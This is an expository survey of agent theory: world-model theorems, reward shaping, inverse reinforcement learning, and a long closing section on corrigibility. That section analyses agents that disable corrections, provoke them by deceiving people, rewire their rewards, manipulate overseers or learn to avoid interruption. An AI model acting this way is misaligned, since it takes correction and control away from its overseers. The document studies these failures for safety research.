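The theorem assumes that the agent never chooses at random and sees the full state of the environment. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions. For agents that choose at random, the result holds only if the failure rate is below one half. Otherwise, an agent could flip a coin between each pair of goals and always have at least half the best chance of success, while its choices revealed nothing about the environment. The error limits are also weaker. With p = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, they are about 0.19 at depth 51 and 0.046 at depth 501.

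The extension to hidden states applies even if every state looks the same to the agent. Such an agent can still succeed because the goals refer to the true states and have no time limit. It only has to know which of the two goals is more likely and choose its first action accordingly. After that, it can move at random until it has pressed the button often enough by accident, and its chance of success is as high as if it could see the states. It may not even notice that it has achieved the goal.

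Cifuentes points out that the result fails if the goals refer to what the agent observes. In that case, if all states look the same, an agent can be optimal without knowing anything about the transitions between them. Rewarding speed might also invalidate the result, because moving at random would no longer be optimal. Goyal and Yadav take a different approach to hidden states in *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets*. They assume that the environment can be reset, so the agent can be tested repeatedly from the same history. An agent that is optimal for a rich enough class of goals must then contain a model that predicts its observations.

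Cifuentes also showed that much simpler goals are enough. In the original proof, "at most k openings" covers every possible order of openings and failures, so the number of alternatives grows very quickly. The new proof gives the agent a choice between only two sequences, such as one opening or three failures in a row. If an optimal agent prefers three failures to one opening, the probability of opening is at most about 0.318. If it also prefers one opening to four failures, the probability is at least about 0.276, so the two choices narrow it to a range of about 0.04.

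### Tests on simulated agents

Richens and colleagues tested a similar procedure in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained each agent on between 500 and 10,000 steps of random experience, with ten agents for each amount. They then used the procedure to estimate the transition probabilities from the agents' choices alone.

For agents with 10,000 steps of experience, the average error fell from 0.066 with goals of depth 10 to 0.031 with goals of depth 600. For agents with only 500 steps, it fell from 0.171 to 0.155. There are 100 combinations of state and action, so these agents had tried each about five times on average. The remaining error probably came from what the agents did not know, which no procedure could recover from their choices.

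Every agent failed completely at some goals, so each had a worst-case failure rate of 1 and the theorem guaranteed nothing about them. The procedure still worked because their average failure rate was low. This suggests that the theorem's condition is stricter than necessary, at least in small environments.

Richens and colleagues tested whether the procedure could recover an agent's model without access to the agent's internals. They had built each agent to learn a model from its experience and plan with it, so they knew in advance that there was a model to find. The experiment therefore does not show that agents built without an explicit model come to contain one.

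### Agents that know only part of the world

Richens and colleagues note that for any failure rate below 1, the recovered model can be made as accurate as desired by using deep enough goals. This requires the agent to stay within that failure rate on those goals, and *World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves that many agents cannot. If a deterministic agent is not optimal and its actions depend only on the current state and the goal, then for any failure rate below 1, it exceeds that rate on some sufficiently deep goal.

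Their alternative is to test each transition separately, with goals whose best chance of success depends only on that transition. This suits agents that model some parts of the world accurately and others poorly. For example, a program that carries out tasks on the web may depend on a few critical steps, such as logging in, while errors in its model of pages it never uses don't matter.

For p = 0.5, δ = 0.1 and n = 51, Lu and colleagues' error limit is about 0.043, less than half of Richens and colleagues' limit. At n = 501, the two limits are almost equal, because part of Lu and colleagues' limit depends only on the failure rate and does not shrink with depth. Their test also needs the true transition probability as an input, so it can confirm that an agent knows this probability but cannot discover an unknown one. For transitions that fail the test, they proved that any model built from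 the agent's behaviour must differ from the true one.

### Is recoverable information a model?

The condition in Richens and colleagues' theorem is much harder to satisfy trivially than the one in Conant and Ashby's, because no agent that responds to all goals in the same way can meet it. In the example with the button, an agent that always turned left would be choosing "at most k openings" even for k = 0, where its chance of success is only 0.002.

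A lookup table can meet it, though. *Robust Finite Policies are Nontrivially Structured* points out that in any finite environment, a table listing the best action for enough goals and histories comes as close to optimal as one likes. So for any failure rate above zero, some finite table satisfies the theorem. The procedure would recover the transition probabilities from this table as well as from an agent that plans. The table never predicts anything, and its entries reflect the probabilities only because whoever filled it in took them into account.

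Such a table contains a world model as Richens and colleagues use the term, which covers any information from which one can predict the environment. Thobani's objection to the older theorems would also apply here, because Thobani requires a model to make predictions that the agent can use to guide its behaviour. Richens and colleagues acknowledge proving only that the policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses it to plan.

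Altair's limit on description length would exclude the table, because the number of possible goals grows doubly exponentially with depth, or singly exponentially for goals with only two alternatives, according to Cifuentes's calculation. But the theorem has no such limit, and it uses only the agent's behavior, so it can't show whether the agent is a table or a planner.

Researchers have to look inside an agent to find out whether it uses its model. In neural networks, they search for internal activity that represents the state of the world, such as the position of pieces on a game board. They then alter this activity and check whether the network acts as if the world had changed. Richens and colleagues warn that this method risks circular reasoning. Researchers who use it expect the agent to respond sensibly to the altered state, and the 2024 theorem shows that an agent that responds sensibly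 to enough such changes must already have a causal model.

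## Reward functions across environments: what shaping preserves and what behaviour reveals

Richens and colleagues started from known goals and used an agent's choices to infer how its environment works. Inferring an agent's goal from its choices in a known environment is harder, because many reward functions have the same best policy. Designers face the same ambiguity when they add rewards to speed up learning, since a bonus that leaves the best policy unchanged in one environment may change it in another.

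Both problems require separating the reward from the rest of the environment. The *dynamics* give the probability of each next state for every state and action, and the reward function assigns a number to each step. Values here are discounted sums without the factor 1 − γ, and rewards can be negative or larger than 1.

### A bonus for progress

An agent that gets a reward only at the goal has little to guide it, so designers often add *shaping* rewards for progress. In 1998, Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm rewarded an agent for driving a simulated bicycle towards a goal but did not penalise it for driving away. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, quotes their report that the agent drove in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point.

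A smaller loop shows when this happens. Suppose an agent at A can leave through an exit, which gives a single reward, or go to B, from which it can only return to A. The designer adds a bonus of 3 for each step from A to B. A round trip takes two steps, so with γ = 0.95, going back and forth forever earns

3 + 3γ² + 3γ⁴ + … = 3 / (1 − 0.9025) ≈ 30.8

The bonus does no harm if the exit reward is 50, because the agent still leaves at once. But if the exit reward is 20, the agent never leaves, even though the loop is worth nothing without the bonus.

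### Why differences of potential are safe

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified the bonuses that leave the best policy unchanged whatever the dynamics and the original reward. For a step from state s to state s′, such a bonus has the form

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The *potential* Φ can be any bounded function that assigns a number to each state. Along a path s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, the discounted bonuses add up to

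(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + γ²(γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)) + …

The term γΦ(s₁) appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so it cancels, and so does each later term except the last. After T steps only γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀) is left, and γ^T Φ(s_T) shrinks to zero as T grows. The total bonus is therefore −Φ(s₀), which depends only on the starting state. Every policy's value changes by the same amount, so the ranking of policies stays the same. This derivation doesn't use the dynamics or the original reward, so it holds in every environment.

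In the loop, let A and the exit have potential 0 and let B have potential 3.16. The step from A to B still earns a bonus of 3. The step back now has a penalty of 3.16, which is discounted to 3 because it comes one step later. The round trip therefore earns nothing, so the agent takes the exit even if the reward there is only 20.

*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that every step of a loop can still earn a bonus. If every state has potential −10 and the discount factor is 0.95, each step earns 0.5. But the agent earns the same bonus wherever it goes, for a discounted total of 10, so it gains nothing by looping.

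Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* explains the result another way. A learner with potential-based bonuses makes exactly the same updates as one without bonuses that starts with estimates based on the potential. The potential therefore works like an initial guess, which experience can correct. Klassen notes that the best guess is the optimal value of each state, because the optimal value with the bonus is then zero everywhere, which makes learning easy.

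### Why every other bonus fails somewhere

Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) explain that, without discounting, the bonuses around any loop must add up to zero. With discounting, a safe bonus must come from a potential, because for any other bonus one can construct an environment where it changes the best policy.

Suppose two actions lead from the same state to the same next state but earn bonuses of 3 and 1. If the original reward is 1 higher for the action with the smaller bonus, that action is better, but the bonuses will make the agent choose the other one. A safe bonus can therefore depend only on the current and next states.

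Now let s₀ be a state where the agent stays once it arrives, and compare two routes to it from s₁. One is direct and the other passes through s₂. The indirect route earns more in bonuses than the direct one by

D = F(s₁, s₂) + γF(s₂, s₀) − F(s₁, s₀) − γF(s₀, s₀)

The last term is there because an agent on the direct route arrives a step earlier and so collects the bonus for staying at s₀ one extra time. If D is not zero, we can choose original rewards that favour the route with the smaller bonus by half the difference. That route is then better under the original rewards, but the agent takes the other one.

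If D is zero for every choice of s₁ and s₂, rearranging the equation gives F(s₁, s₂) = γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁), where

Φ(s) = −F(s, s₀) − γF(s₀, s₀) / (1 − γ)

So a bonus that passes this test in all environments must come from a potential. The bonus of 3 for going from A to B fails the test even without a loop. If B also has an exit, the detour through B has D = 3, and an agent will take the detour even if leaving directly from A is worth 1.5 more.

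The proof depends on being free to choose the environment. A designer who knows the environment can safely use other bonuses, such as the bonus of 3 in an environment where the exit gives a reward of 50.

Tasks that end after a finite number of steps need an extra condition, because the term γ^T Φ(s_T) no longer shrinks to zero. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) gives the usual remedy of setting the potential of every final state to zero. Otherwise, an agent one step away from two exits might prefer one with reward 1 and potential 10 to one with reward 5 and potential 0, because the shaping bonus adds 9.5 to the worse exit.

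Researchers have also tried to keep other bonuses from changing the best policy. According to *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025), a method from 2015 converts any bonus into a potential that depends on the state, the action and the time. Behboudian and colleagues showed in 2022 that this conversion can still change the best policy. They proposed reducing the bonus to zero by the end of training.

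### The zero reward explains everything

Shaping also limits what an observer can learn from behaviour. If two reward functions differ only by a potential-based bonus, the same policies are optimal under both in every environment, so an observer cannot tell the two reward functions apart by watching an optimal agent.

*Inverse reinforcement learning* is the attempt to infer an agent's reward function from its behaviour. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) starts from the degenerate solution in which every state has reward zero. Every policy is then optimal, so this reward function fits anything the agent does and can't be used to predict its behaviour.

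Less trivial reward functions can also explain the same behaviour. In one of their examples, an agent in a grid always takes a shortest path to square x. Perhaps only x is rewarding, or perhaps square y has a smaller reward and the agent passes through it whenever this doesn't lengthen its path. An observer who can move the walls can find out which is true. In one rearranged grid, the agent goes to y when x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most 4, which shows that y is rewarding and sets a lower limit on its reward relative to that of x.

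### Finding the reward by choosing environments

Amin and Singh proved that an observer who can choose any dynamics needs only a few environments to recover the reward of every state. They assumed that the observer sees the agent's whole policy in each environment and that the agent always acts optimally.

To find the best state, the observer pairs off the states and lets the agent either stay in its current state or move to that state's partner. The agent's choice shows which of the two it prefers. One environment can test all the pairs at once and eliminate half of the candidates. With 1,000 states, ten environments are enough to find the best state, and another ten are enough to find the worst.

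The observer then offers a gamble in each remaining state. The agent can stay where it is forever or take a gamble that leads to either the best state or the worst. Suppose the worst state is worth 0, the best 1 and the current state 0.7. The agent will refuse a 50 per cent chance of the best state, which shows that its current state is worth at least 0.5. It will then accept a 75 per cent chance, which shows that the value is at most 0.75. Each further gamble halves the range, and one environment can again test all states at once. Seven environments are enough to find every reward to within 0.01, bringing the total to 27.

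Even an observer who tries every possible environment cannot determine three things:

- the zero point, because adding the same number to every state's reward changes no decision
- the unit, because multiplying all rewards by a positive number changes no decision either
- whether the reward is constant, because an agent that is indifferent to everything might happen to act exactly like one with a goal

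Amin and Singh consider the first two harmless, since rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 represent the same preferences as 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1 on a different scale. They set aside the constant reward by requiring the method to be right only for agents that are not indifferent. Trying all environments therefore rules out every reward function with different preferences except the constant one.

Non-constant potentials cause no ambiguity here because each reward depends on a single state, while the bonus from such a potential depends on two successive states. A constant potential gives a constant bonus.

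In practice, observers can rarely choose the dynamics freely. Amin and Singh also simulated an observer who could only place walls in a 10 × 10 grid, where one square had reward 10, five had reward 1 and the rest had none. With a single maze, even the best method they tried misjudged the reward of at least one square by more than 5. When the observer chose each new maze to rule out as many reward functions as possible, the largest error fell to about 0.27 after 25 mazes, compared with about 0.97 when the mazes were chosen at random.

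Amin, Jiang and Singh extended this work in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017), aiming to generalise to new tasks as well as explain behaviour in the observed ones.

### Carrying a learned reward to new dynamics

A learned reward function is useful because an agent can apply it in situations where nobody has shown it what to do, and where a copied policy may fail. But a reward function that fits all the behaviour in training can still be wrong once the dynamics change.

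*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves an extreme version of this for rewards that depend on the next state. Whatever values we choose for the actions whose results differ under the new dynamics, some reward function gives them those values and is still indistinguishable from the true one in training. Suppose an action leads to either of two rooms with equal probability, and each room gives a reward of 1. Rewards of 10 and −8 have the same average, so they fit the training behaviour just as well. If the action later leads to the first room 90 per cent of the time, it is still worth 1 under the true rewards but 8.2 under the others.

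Behaviour across environments reveals more about a reward that depends only on the current state and action. An observer who sees an agent always go through the left door cannot tell whether it values using that door or being in the room behind it. The two explanations differ by a potential-based bonus for that room. If someone swaps the rooms, an agent that values the door still goes left, while one that values the room goes right. Each set of dynamics leaves a different ambiguity, so observing the agent under two sufficiently different sets can determine the reward up to a constant.

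Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used angles to measure how much two sets of dynamics differ in this respect. They proved that a reward learned from two experts can transfer to any dynamics if the experts' dynamics differ enough. A reward learned from one expert transfers only to slightly changed dynamics, and only if a further condition holds.

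Their experts are *noisily rational*, meaning they choose better actions more often but not always. An expert with the zero reward would therefore choose all actions equally often, so any consistent preference also rules out that reward.

Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, studied which dynamics to show the expert when demonstrations are hard to obtain. Their method tries all the available dynamics in turn, then repeatedly picks the one that should reveal most about the still-uncertain parts of the reward. They proved that the resulting policies' worst shortfall across the available dynamics shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations.

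For other dynamics, the guarantee has an additional error term that no amount of data removes, because it comes from parts of the reward that none of the available dynamics can reveal. For example, if nobody ever swaps the rooms, more demonstrations will not show whether the agent values the door or the room.

Villin and colleagues tested the method on random environments with 20 states, using 100 demonstrations and ten available sets of dynamics. The table gives the worst shortfall across 1,000 new sets of dynamics.

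| Demonstrations come from | Available dynamics all differ about equally | Some differ much more than others |
|---|---|---|
| One set of dynamics | 0.18 | 0.24 |
| All ten in turn | 0.03 | 0.20 |
| The method's choice | 0.03 | 0.14 |

Variety accounts for most of the improvement in the first column, and choosing environments well matters only in the second. In a separate test, the method often chose mazes whose goals were walled off. The expert moved at random in these mazes, which showed that no square it could reach was better than any other.

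The experiments used small environments, and the theory assumes that the observer knows which features the reward depends on. *Scalable Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Tran, Wan and colleagues, 2026) addresses a different practical problem, which is that one agent may never visit some of the states that matter in the new environment. The method combines data from many agents with different rewards in the same environment, and assumes that a few common factors account for all the rewards. An agent then doesn't have to visit every state, as long as others do.

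### When the way of planning is also unknown

All these methods assume that the observer knows how the agent turns its goals into actions. Someone who keeps losing at chess may want to win but play badly, or may be losing on purpose. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that without assumptions about how the agent plans, its behaviour does not rule out any reward function.

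They describe a person by a reward function and a *planner*, which turns any reward function into a policy. A pair fits if its planner turns its reward function into the person's actual policy. For any reward function, some planner produces that policy, because a planner may ignore its input. The table lists three degenerate pairs that fit every possible person.

| Planner | Reward function |
|---|---|
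| Ignores the reward and follows the person's policy | 0 for everything |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever the person does, 0 for anything else |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever the person does, 0 for anything else |

Every pair of reward function and planning method that fits a person's behaviour has an opposite that also fits, in which the reward function is negated and the person plans to minimise it. More observation cannot show which pair is correct, because the theorem already assumes the observer knows what the person would do in every situation.

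An assistant that tries to serve this person could do great harm. Armstrong and Mindermann show that, whatever the assistant does, some reward function that fits the evidence gives it at least half of the largest possible regret. The coin flip had a similar problem when the choice between two doors was final.

### Why simplicity does not help

Armstrong and Mindermann show that a preference for simple explanations favours the degenerate pairs, even though the same preference avoids the no-free-lunch theorems for learning.

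Applying the planner to the reward function gives the person's policy, so no pair that fits can be much simpler than the policy. The degenerate pairs are close to this minimum because a short program can build each of them from the policy. For example, if the policy takes a million bits to describe, the extra program takes 100, and the true pair needs 10,000 more than the policy, then a simplicity prior gives the degenerate pair 2^9,900 times as much weight as the true one.

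Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the true pair is more complex, and they support this with informal arguments. A reasonable account of a person has to explain the strength of each bias, for example why an irrelevant number influences what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. People also disagree about what counts as rational, so the policy alone does not seem to settle these details. But even if the conjecture is false, simplicity cannot distinguish the true pair from its opposite, because their lengths differ by only a few bits.

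These results assume a reasonable reference machine, because on a contrived one the true pair could have a one-bit program. Changing the measure of simplicity doesn't help much. The degenerate pairs are still simple when running time is counted, and limiting the complexity of only the planner or only the reward function still admits some of them. Requiring the planner and reward function to be about equally complex would exclude all three pairs in the table, but one could build other degenerate pairs that divide the complexity evenly.

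### Assumptions that narrow the reward down

Assumptions about the planner or the reward function do help, but they have to come from somewhere other than the observed behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann call them *normative assumptions* because they include a view of what counts as approximately rational.

The strongest assumption about planning is that the person plans perfectly. This excludes planners that ignore the reward or minimize it, but not a reward of 1 for whatever the person does, since a perfect planner with that reward would behave the same way. A new environment can exclude that reward if the reward function must stay the same. Someone with that reward would take the same action in each state even after the dynamics changed, while someone who wants to reach a place would change route. Amin and Singh's method works because it combines an assumption about planning with a choice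 of environments.

People do not plan perfectly, however, and noisy rationality covers only random mistakes. If someone makes the same mistake every time, a method that assumes noisy rationality will tend to treat the mistake as a preference. Villin and colleagues extend their guarantee to imperfect experts, but with an additional error proportional to how far the expert falls short of the assumed behaviour. Other researchers have modelled particular biases, such as planning only a few steps ahead, and inferred them together with the preferences, but this works only for biases they thought to include.

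People judge one another's goals all the time and often agree, which Armstrong and Mindermann take as a sign that people share normative assumptions. How a person reaches a decision might also help reveal their goals. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice calls Bob's bet in a poker game, which she could do either to win money or to flatter Bob by letting him win. If she wants money, she may have calculated from the cards that she will probably win. If she wants to flatter Bob, she may have concluded from his confidence that he has the better hand.

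If Alice were a computer program, an observer could find her goal by reading the code, as long as the variables mean what their names suggest. For a human Alice, the observer would first have to find out what the corresponding brain activity represents. It would be easier to watch her play when she knows Bob's hand, but this reveals her goal only if the observer already assumes that she is reasonably good at getting what she wants.

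## Corrigibility in every environment

Designers who cannot be sure what people want will sometimes give an agent the wrong goal, so they need to be able to correct the agent or switch it off. Almost any goal gives an agent a reason to prevent this, because it will usually achieve less of the goal if it is changed or stopped. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) calls an agent corrigible if it cooperates with what its creators regard as a corrective intervention, despite having a reason to resist. Researchers have since looked for goals and learning methods that produce this behaviour in every environment, and have proved that some of them cannot exist.

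### Five conditions and an agent that does nothing

Soares and colleagues set five conditions for an agent with a shutdown button. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, restates them roughly as follows:

1. The agent shuts down when someone presses the button.
2. It does not stop people from pressing the button.
3. It does not press the button itself or cause others to press it.
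4. Any agents that it creates also obey shutdown commands.
5. As long as nobody presses the button, it pursues its normal goal as well as it can.

An agent that never does anything meets the first four conditions. It leaves the button alone, creates no other agents and has no activity to continue after a shutdown command. The fifth condition requires the agent to pursue a goal, and whether the idle agent meets it depends on the goal. If the goal gives the same reward whatever happens, every policy maximises that reward, so the idle agent meets all five conditions.

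Soares and colleagues also described corrigibility more broadly: a corrigible agent tends to repair broken safety measures, or at least to report the damage. An agent that does nothing would not meet this description, but most later definitions focus on the shutdown button.

The forum post *Corrigibility, Much more detail than anyone wants to Read* proposes a measure of corrigibility that gives an idle agent the top score. It scores an agent by how many futures a person can still reach when the agent is present. The score is highest if the agent leaves all of these futures open and lowest if it leaves only one. In the post's toy world, the agent and the person share a battery, and each move uses one unit. If the battery holds five units and the agent uses three, the person can reach only the places within two moves, whereas an idle agent leaves all five units for the person.

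The post therefore combines the score with the agent's ordinary utility and lets the designer choose the weights. Disabling the shutdown button lowers the score because it closes off every future in which the person uses the button, but a large enough gain in utility can outweigh this loss. The post suggests that one could probably build toy worlds in which the agent ignores the button whatever the weights.

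Obeying the shutdown button is not enough either. In another of the post's examples, a machine shuts down on request after releasing a swarm of nanobots that consumes the world.

### Three rooms and a planned correction

One argument against finding a corrigible goal uses a small environment with three rooms, A, B and C. The agent has ten steps, and its reward depends only on the room where it ends up. After the first step, a person will correct the agent, and the corrected agent will go to room A. The agent can prevent this by disabling the correction at the first step, and it can then go to any room.

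The agent is *weakly corrigible* to this correction if at least one of its optimal policies leaves the correction alone. It is *strictly corrigible* if all of them do.

Suppose rooms A, B and C are worth 1, 2 and 3. The agent gets 1 if it accepts the correction and ends up in A, and 3 if it disables the correction and goes to C, so it is not even weakly corrigible. It can be weakly corrigible only if it values no room more than A. It can never be strictly corrigible, because it could disable the correction and still go to A for the same reward.

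A designer who does not yet know which correction will be needed wants the agent to accept all of them. But weak corrigibility to a correction towards A requires that no room be worth more than A, and the same must hold for B and C, so all three rooms must have the same reward. The agent is then indifferent between all the outcomes it could achieve, and doing nothing is as good as any other policy.

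Accepting even one particular correction is unusual in a large environment. If someone assigned different rewards to the rooms at random, the probability that A is the best room would be 1/3 with three rooms and 1/100 with a hundred. An agent that accepts the correction because A is the best room was already willing to go there, so the correction adds little.

### When the agent starts to seek correction

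The reward can also depend on whether a correction has taken place. Suppose the designer adds a bonus of 3 if the agent ends up corrected. A corrected agent in room A then gets 4, while an uncorrected one gets at most 3. The agent therefore strictly prefers to accept the correction, whether it leads to A, B or C.

Now suppose the dynamics change so that nobody corrects the agent by default, but the agent can provoke a correction, for example by deceiving the person. The table shows what the agent does under different bonuses if the correction leads to room A.

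| Bonus for ending up corrected | Correction happens unless the agent disables it | Correction happens only if the agent provokes it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Disables it | Leaves the person alone |
| 2 | Is indifferent | Is indifferent |
| 3 | Leaves the person alone | Provokes it |

No value of the bonus makes the agent strictly prefer to leave the person alone in both environments. A bonus of 2 makes it indifferent only if the correction leads to A. If the correction leads to B, the corrected agent gets 4, so the agent will provoke the correction.

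The reward function ranks the final outcomes the same way even when the dynamics change. Leaving the person alone leads to a corrected outcome in one environment and an uncorrected outcome in the other. To leave the person alone in both, the agent would have to prefer the corrected outcome in the first and the uncorrected outcome in the second, which a fixed ranking doesn't allow.

The person's choice of correction may also depend on what they see. An agent that can influence what they see has less reason to avoid correction, because one of the available corrections may suit its original goal. It then has a reason to manipulate the person into choosing that one.

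### Specifying behaviour for each environment

One response is to start with behaviour instead of rewards. For each set of dynamics, the designer lists the policies that would count as corrigible, then looks for a way of reasoning that always produces one of them. In the example, a policy is acceptable in one environment if it does not disable the correction, and in the other if it does not provoke it. The requirement still covers every environment, but the designer no longer needs a single ranking of outcomes. The designer does have to know what counts as interference in each environment, which is easy with three rooms but hard in the real world.

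Some rewards already depend on the dynamics. *Attainable utility preservation*, a method from 2020, subtracts a penalty from the reward whenever an action changes the agent's ability to achieve a range of other goals, compared with doing nothing. Where inaction leads to correction, disabling the correction greatly changes what the agent can achieve, and where it doesn't, provoking a correction changes it just as much. The same formula therefore discourages interference in both environments.

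The argument about fixed rankings does not apply to this method, but the method encourages an agent to accept shutdown mainly when doing nothing would lead to immediate shutdown. It does not generally make an agent accept changes to its policy. Inaction also has no penalty by definition, so if the penalty has enough weight, the best policy is to do nothing.

### An action that rewrites the reward

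Nayebi proved an impossibility result for a broader class of environments. They have finitely many states, which the agent may see only in part, and they all contain three special elements:

- an action that shuts the agent down, after which its reward is 0 forever
- an action that rewires the reward, so that the agent receives a constant amount forever, more than twice the highest ordinary reward
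- catastrophic states, which people consider bad but which give the agent a positive reward

The theorem is that no single reward function can make an agent that maximises its expected discounted reward satisfy all five conditions in every environment in this class.

The proof relies mainly on the rewiring action. Suppose the highest ordinary reward is 1, rewiring gives 2.1 per step and γ = 0.95. Without the scaling factor 1 − γ, ordinary behaviour is worth at most 20 and rewiring is worth 42. The agent therefore rewires its reward and stops pursuing its normal goal. A designer cannot prevent this by raising the ordinary rewards, because the rewired reward is defined to be more than twice the highest of them. Making all ordinary rewards equal, which gave weak corrigibility in the three rooms, does not help either.

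The proof also uses the shutdown action and the catastrophic states, but these add less. Shutdown is worth 0, so an agent that expects a positive reward from continuing will not shut itself down. The five conditions even forbid an agent to seek shutdown, and staying on violates them only if someone has pressed the button. The proof does not model that event separately.

For the catastrophic states, the proof adds a state that the agent can reach only through a catastrophe and that gives half the rewired reward. An agent that cannot rewire its reward will accept the catastrophe to get there, but one that can rewire gets twice as much per step without the catastrophe. The example therefore shows the danger of a badly chosen reward more than a conflict among the five conditions, none of which mentions catastrophes.

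The result also assumes the agent cares about whatever reward it receives after rewiring. An agent that judged the future by its current reward function would see no benefit in replacing that function with a larger constant. So the theorem is mainly about agents that can tamper with their reward. The three-room argument assumes no tampering and depends only on the conflict between preventing correction and seeking it.

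### Ranked objectives

Nayebi proposes to avoid the impossibility by scoring an agent separately on five objectives. In order of priority, they are:

1. waiting for a person's approval
2. keeping the off switch usable
3. telling the truth
4. avoiding large or irreversible effects, measured by a version of attainable utility preservation
5. doing the task

The agent maximises a weighted sum of the five scores, with weights far enough apart that the safety objectives outweigh the task. For example, suppose the weights are 10, 8, 6, 5 and 1, the task score runs from −1 to 1, and the smallest possible impact penalty is 0.5. An assistant that waits for approval but lies, has the largest possible impact and does the task as badly as possible scores

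10 − 6 − 5 − 1 = −2

An assistant that acts without approval but is perfect in every other respect scores

−10 + 6 + 1 = −3

Waiting is therefore better even in this extreme comparison.

Nayebi proved that the scheme works in a one-round game in which the assistant and the person each have incomplete information. The assistant can carry out an action at once, wait for approval or shut itself off. If it waits, the person either approves the action or switches the assistant off. With suitable weights, every optimal assistant waits, tells the truth, minimizes its impact, and then does as well as it can at the task. This result covers all the conditions except the one about created agents, which cannot arise in a single round.

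The scheme succeeds because the game contains no action that rewrites the scores and gives the assistant no way to disable the switch while it waits. Separating the objectives does not avoid the impossibility theorem, since their weighted sum is still a single number. The scheme's own theorem shows that the priorities are strong enough if the scores are right, but an agent in the physical world could interfere with a switch in ways that the scores do not reflect.

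The order of the priorities also favours inactivity. With the weights in the example, the smallest impact lowers the total by 2.5, while the difference between the worst and best performance on the task is 2. If every useful action has some measured impact and the assistant can propose doing nothing, its best policy is to ask for permission to do nothing. The task score favours useful work over idleness only when that work has no measured impact.

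A second theorem covers many rounds and agents that create other agents, provided that every new agent inherits the same five objectives. It also allows for errors in the learned scores and in planning. The probability that the agent ever acts without approval, lies or has an irreversible effect is then at most proportional to the size of these errors.

This guarantee requires the margin in each round to outweigh everything that could happen later. Larger weights alone can achieve this only if the discount factor is below 1/3, an effective horizon of less than 1.5 steps. For more patient agents, Nayebi suggests limiting the rewards to a narrower range. The theorem also covers gradual loss of human control, measured from 0 to 1, but its guarantee is weak. Even if the agent makes none of the listed mistakes, the theorem guarantees only that the probability of the loss exceeding 0.9 within ten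 rounds is at most 96 per cent.

All this depends on the agent keeping its objectives. If an attacker can replace them, no program can decide in general whether the altered agent will ever violate corrigibility.

### Interrupting an agent while it learns

Another approach leaves the agent's goal alone and changes how it learns from interruptions. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a robot that can sort boxes in a warehouse or carry in more important ones from outside. It rains half the time, and whenever the robot gets rained on, a person shuts it down and carries it inside. The robot gets no reward then, so it learns to stay inside, although nobody wanted to discourage it from going out.

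Orseau and Armstrong treat an interruption as a temporary replacement of the agent's policy, not as an event in the environment. An interruption rule determines when this may happen, and an interruption policy sets the agent's actions while it lasts. For example, the interruption policy might make a robot step back from a cliff.

An agent is *safely interruptible* if interruptions do not stop it from learning to act as would be optimal if nobody ever interrupted it again. More precisely, for every interruption rule and every interruption policy, there must be a schedule that raises the probability of interruptions taking effect towards 1. Under this schedule, the agent's own policy must become asymptotically optimal in every environment of the class. The policy's shortfall is measured from the situations that the interrupted agent actually reaches.

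A small example with two states and γ = 0.5 shows why optimising with interruptions in mind is not enough. In the first state, action *b* gives a reward of 0.9 and keeps the agent there, while action *a* gives 1 and moves it to the second state. In the second state, action *a* also gives 1, but an interruption forces the agent to take *b*, which gives 0.

Without interruptions, always choosing *a* is worth

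1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2

Always choosing *b* in the first state is worth 0.9 × 2 = 1.8. Now suppose that interruptions take effect at least half the time in the second state. Even if one counts only the first possible interruption, choosing *a* is worth at most

1 + 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.75

An agent that accounts for the interruptions therefore always chooses *b* and never enters the second state, where someone could interrupt it. Its shortfall, measured without future interruptions, stays at 2 − 1.8 = 0.2, so the agent is not safely interruptible.

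### Why Q-learning passes and Sarsa fails

Like Q-learning, the Sarsa algorithm updates its estimates of long-run reward after every step. Both add the reward just received to a discounted estimate of future reward. For that estimate, Q-learning assumes the agent will take the best next action, even if it takes a different one, while Sarsa uses the action the agent takes.

When an interruption forces a bad action in the second state, Q-learning still updates its estimates as if the best action will follow. Its estimates for the first state approach 2 for *a* and 1.9 for *b*, so it continues to prefer *a*. Sarsa includes the forced action in its estimate, so it learns to prefer *b* and avoid the state where interruptions happen.

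Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is safely interruptible in environments with finitely many states, all reachable from one another, as long as the agent keeps trying every action. Sarsa is not, but a small change fixes it. During an interruption, the modified version updates its estimate with an action drawn from its own policy instead of the forced action.

Interruptions cannot always take effect at first, because if they prevented the agent from ever trying an action in some state, it could not learn how good that action is. The probability that an interruption takes effect can rise towards 1, but only slowly enough that the agent still tries every action in every state infinitely often.

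### All deterministic computable environments

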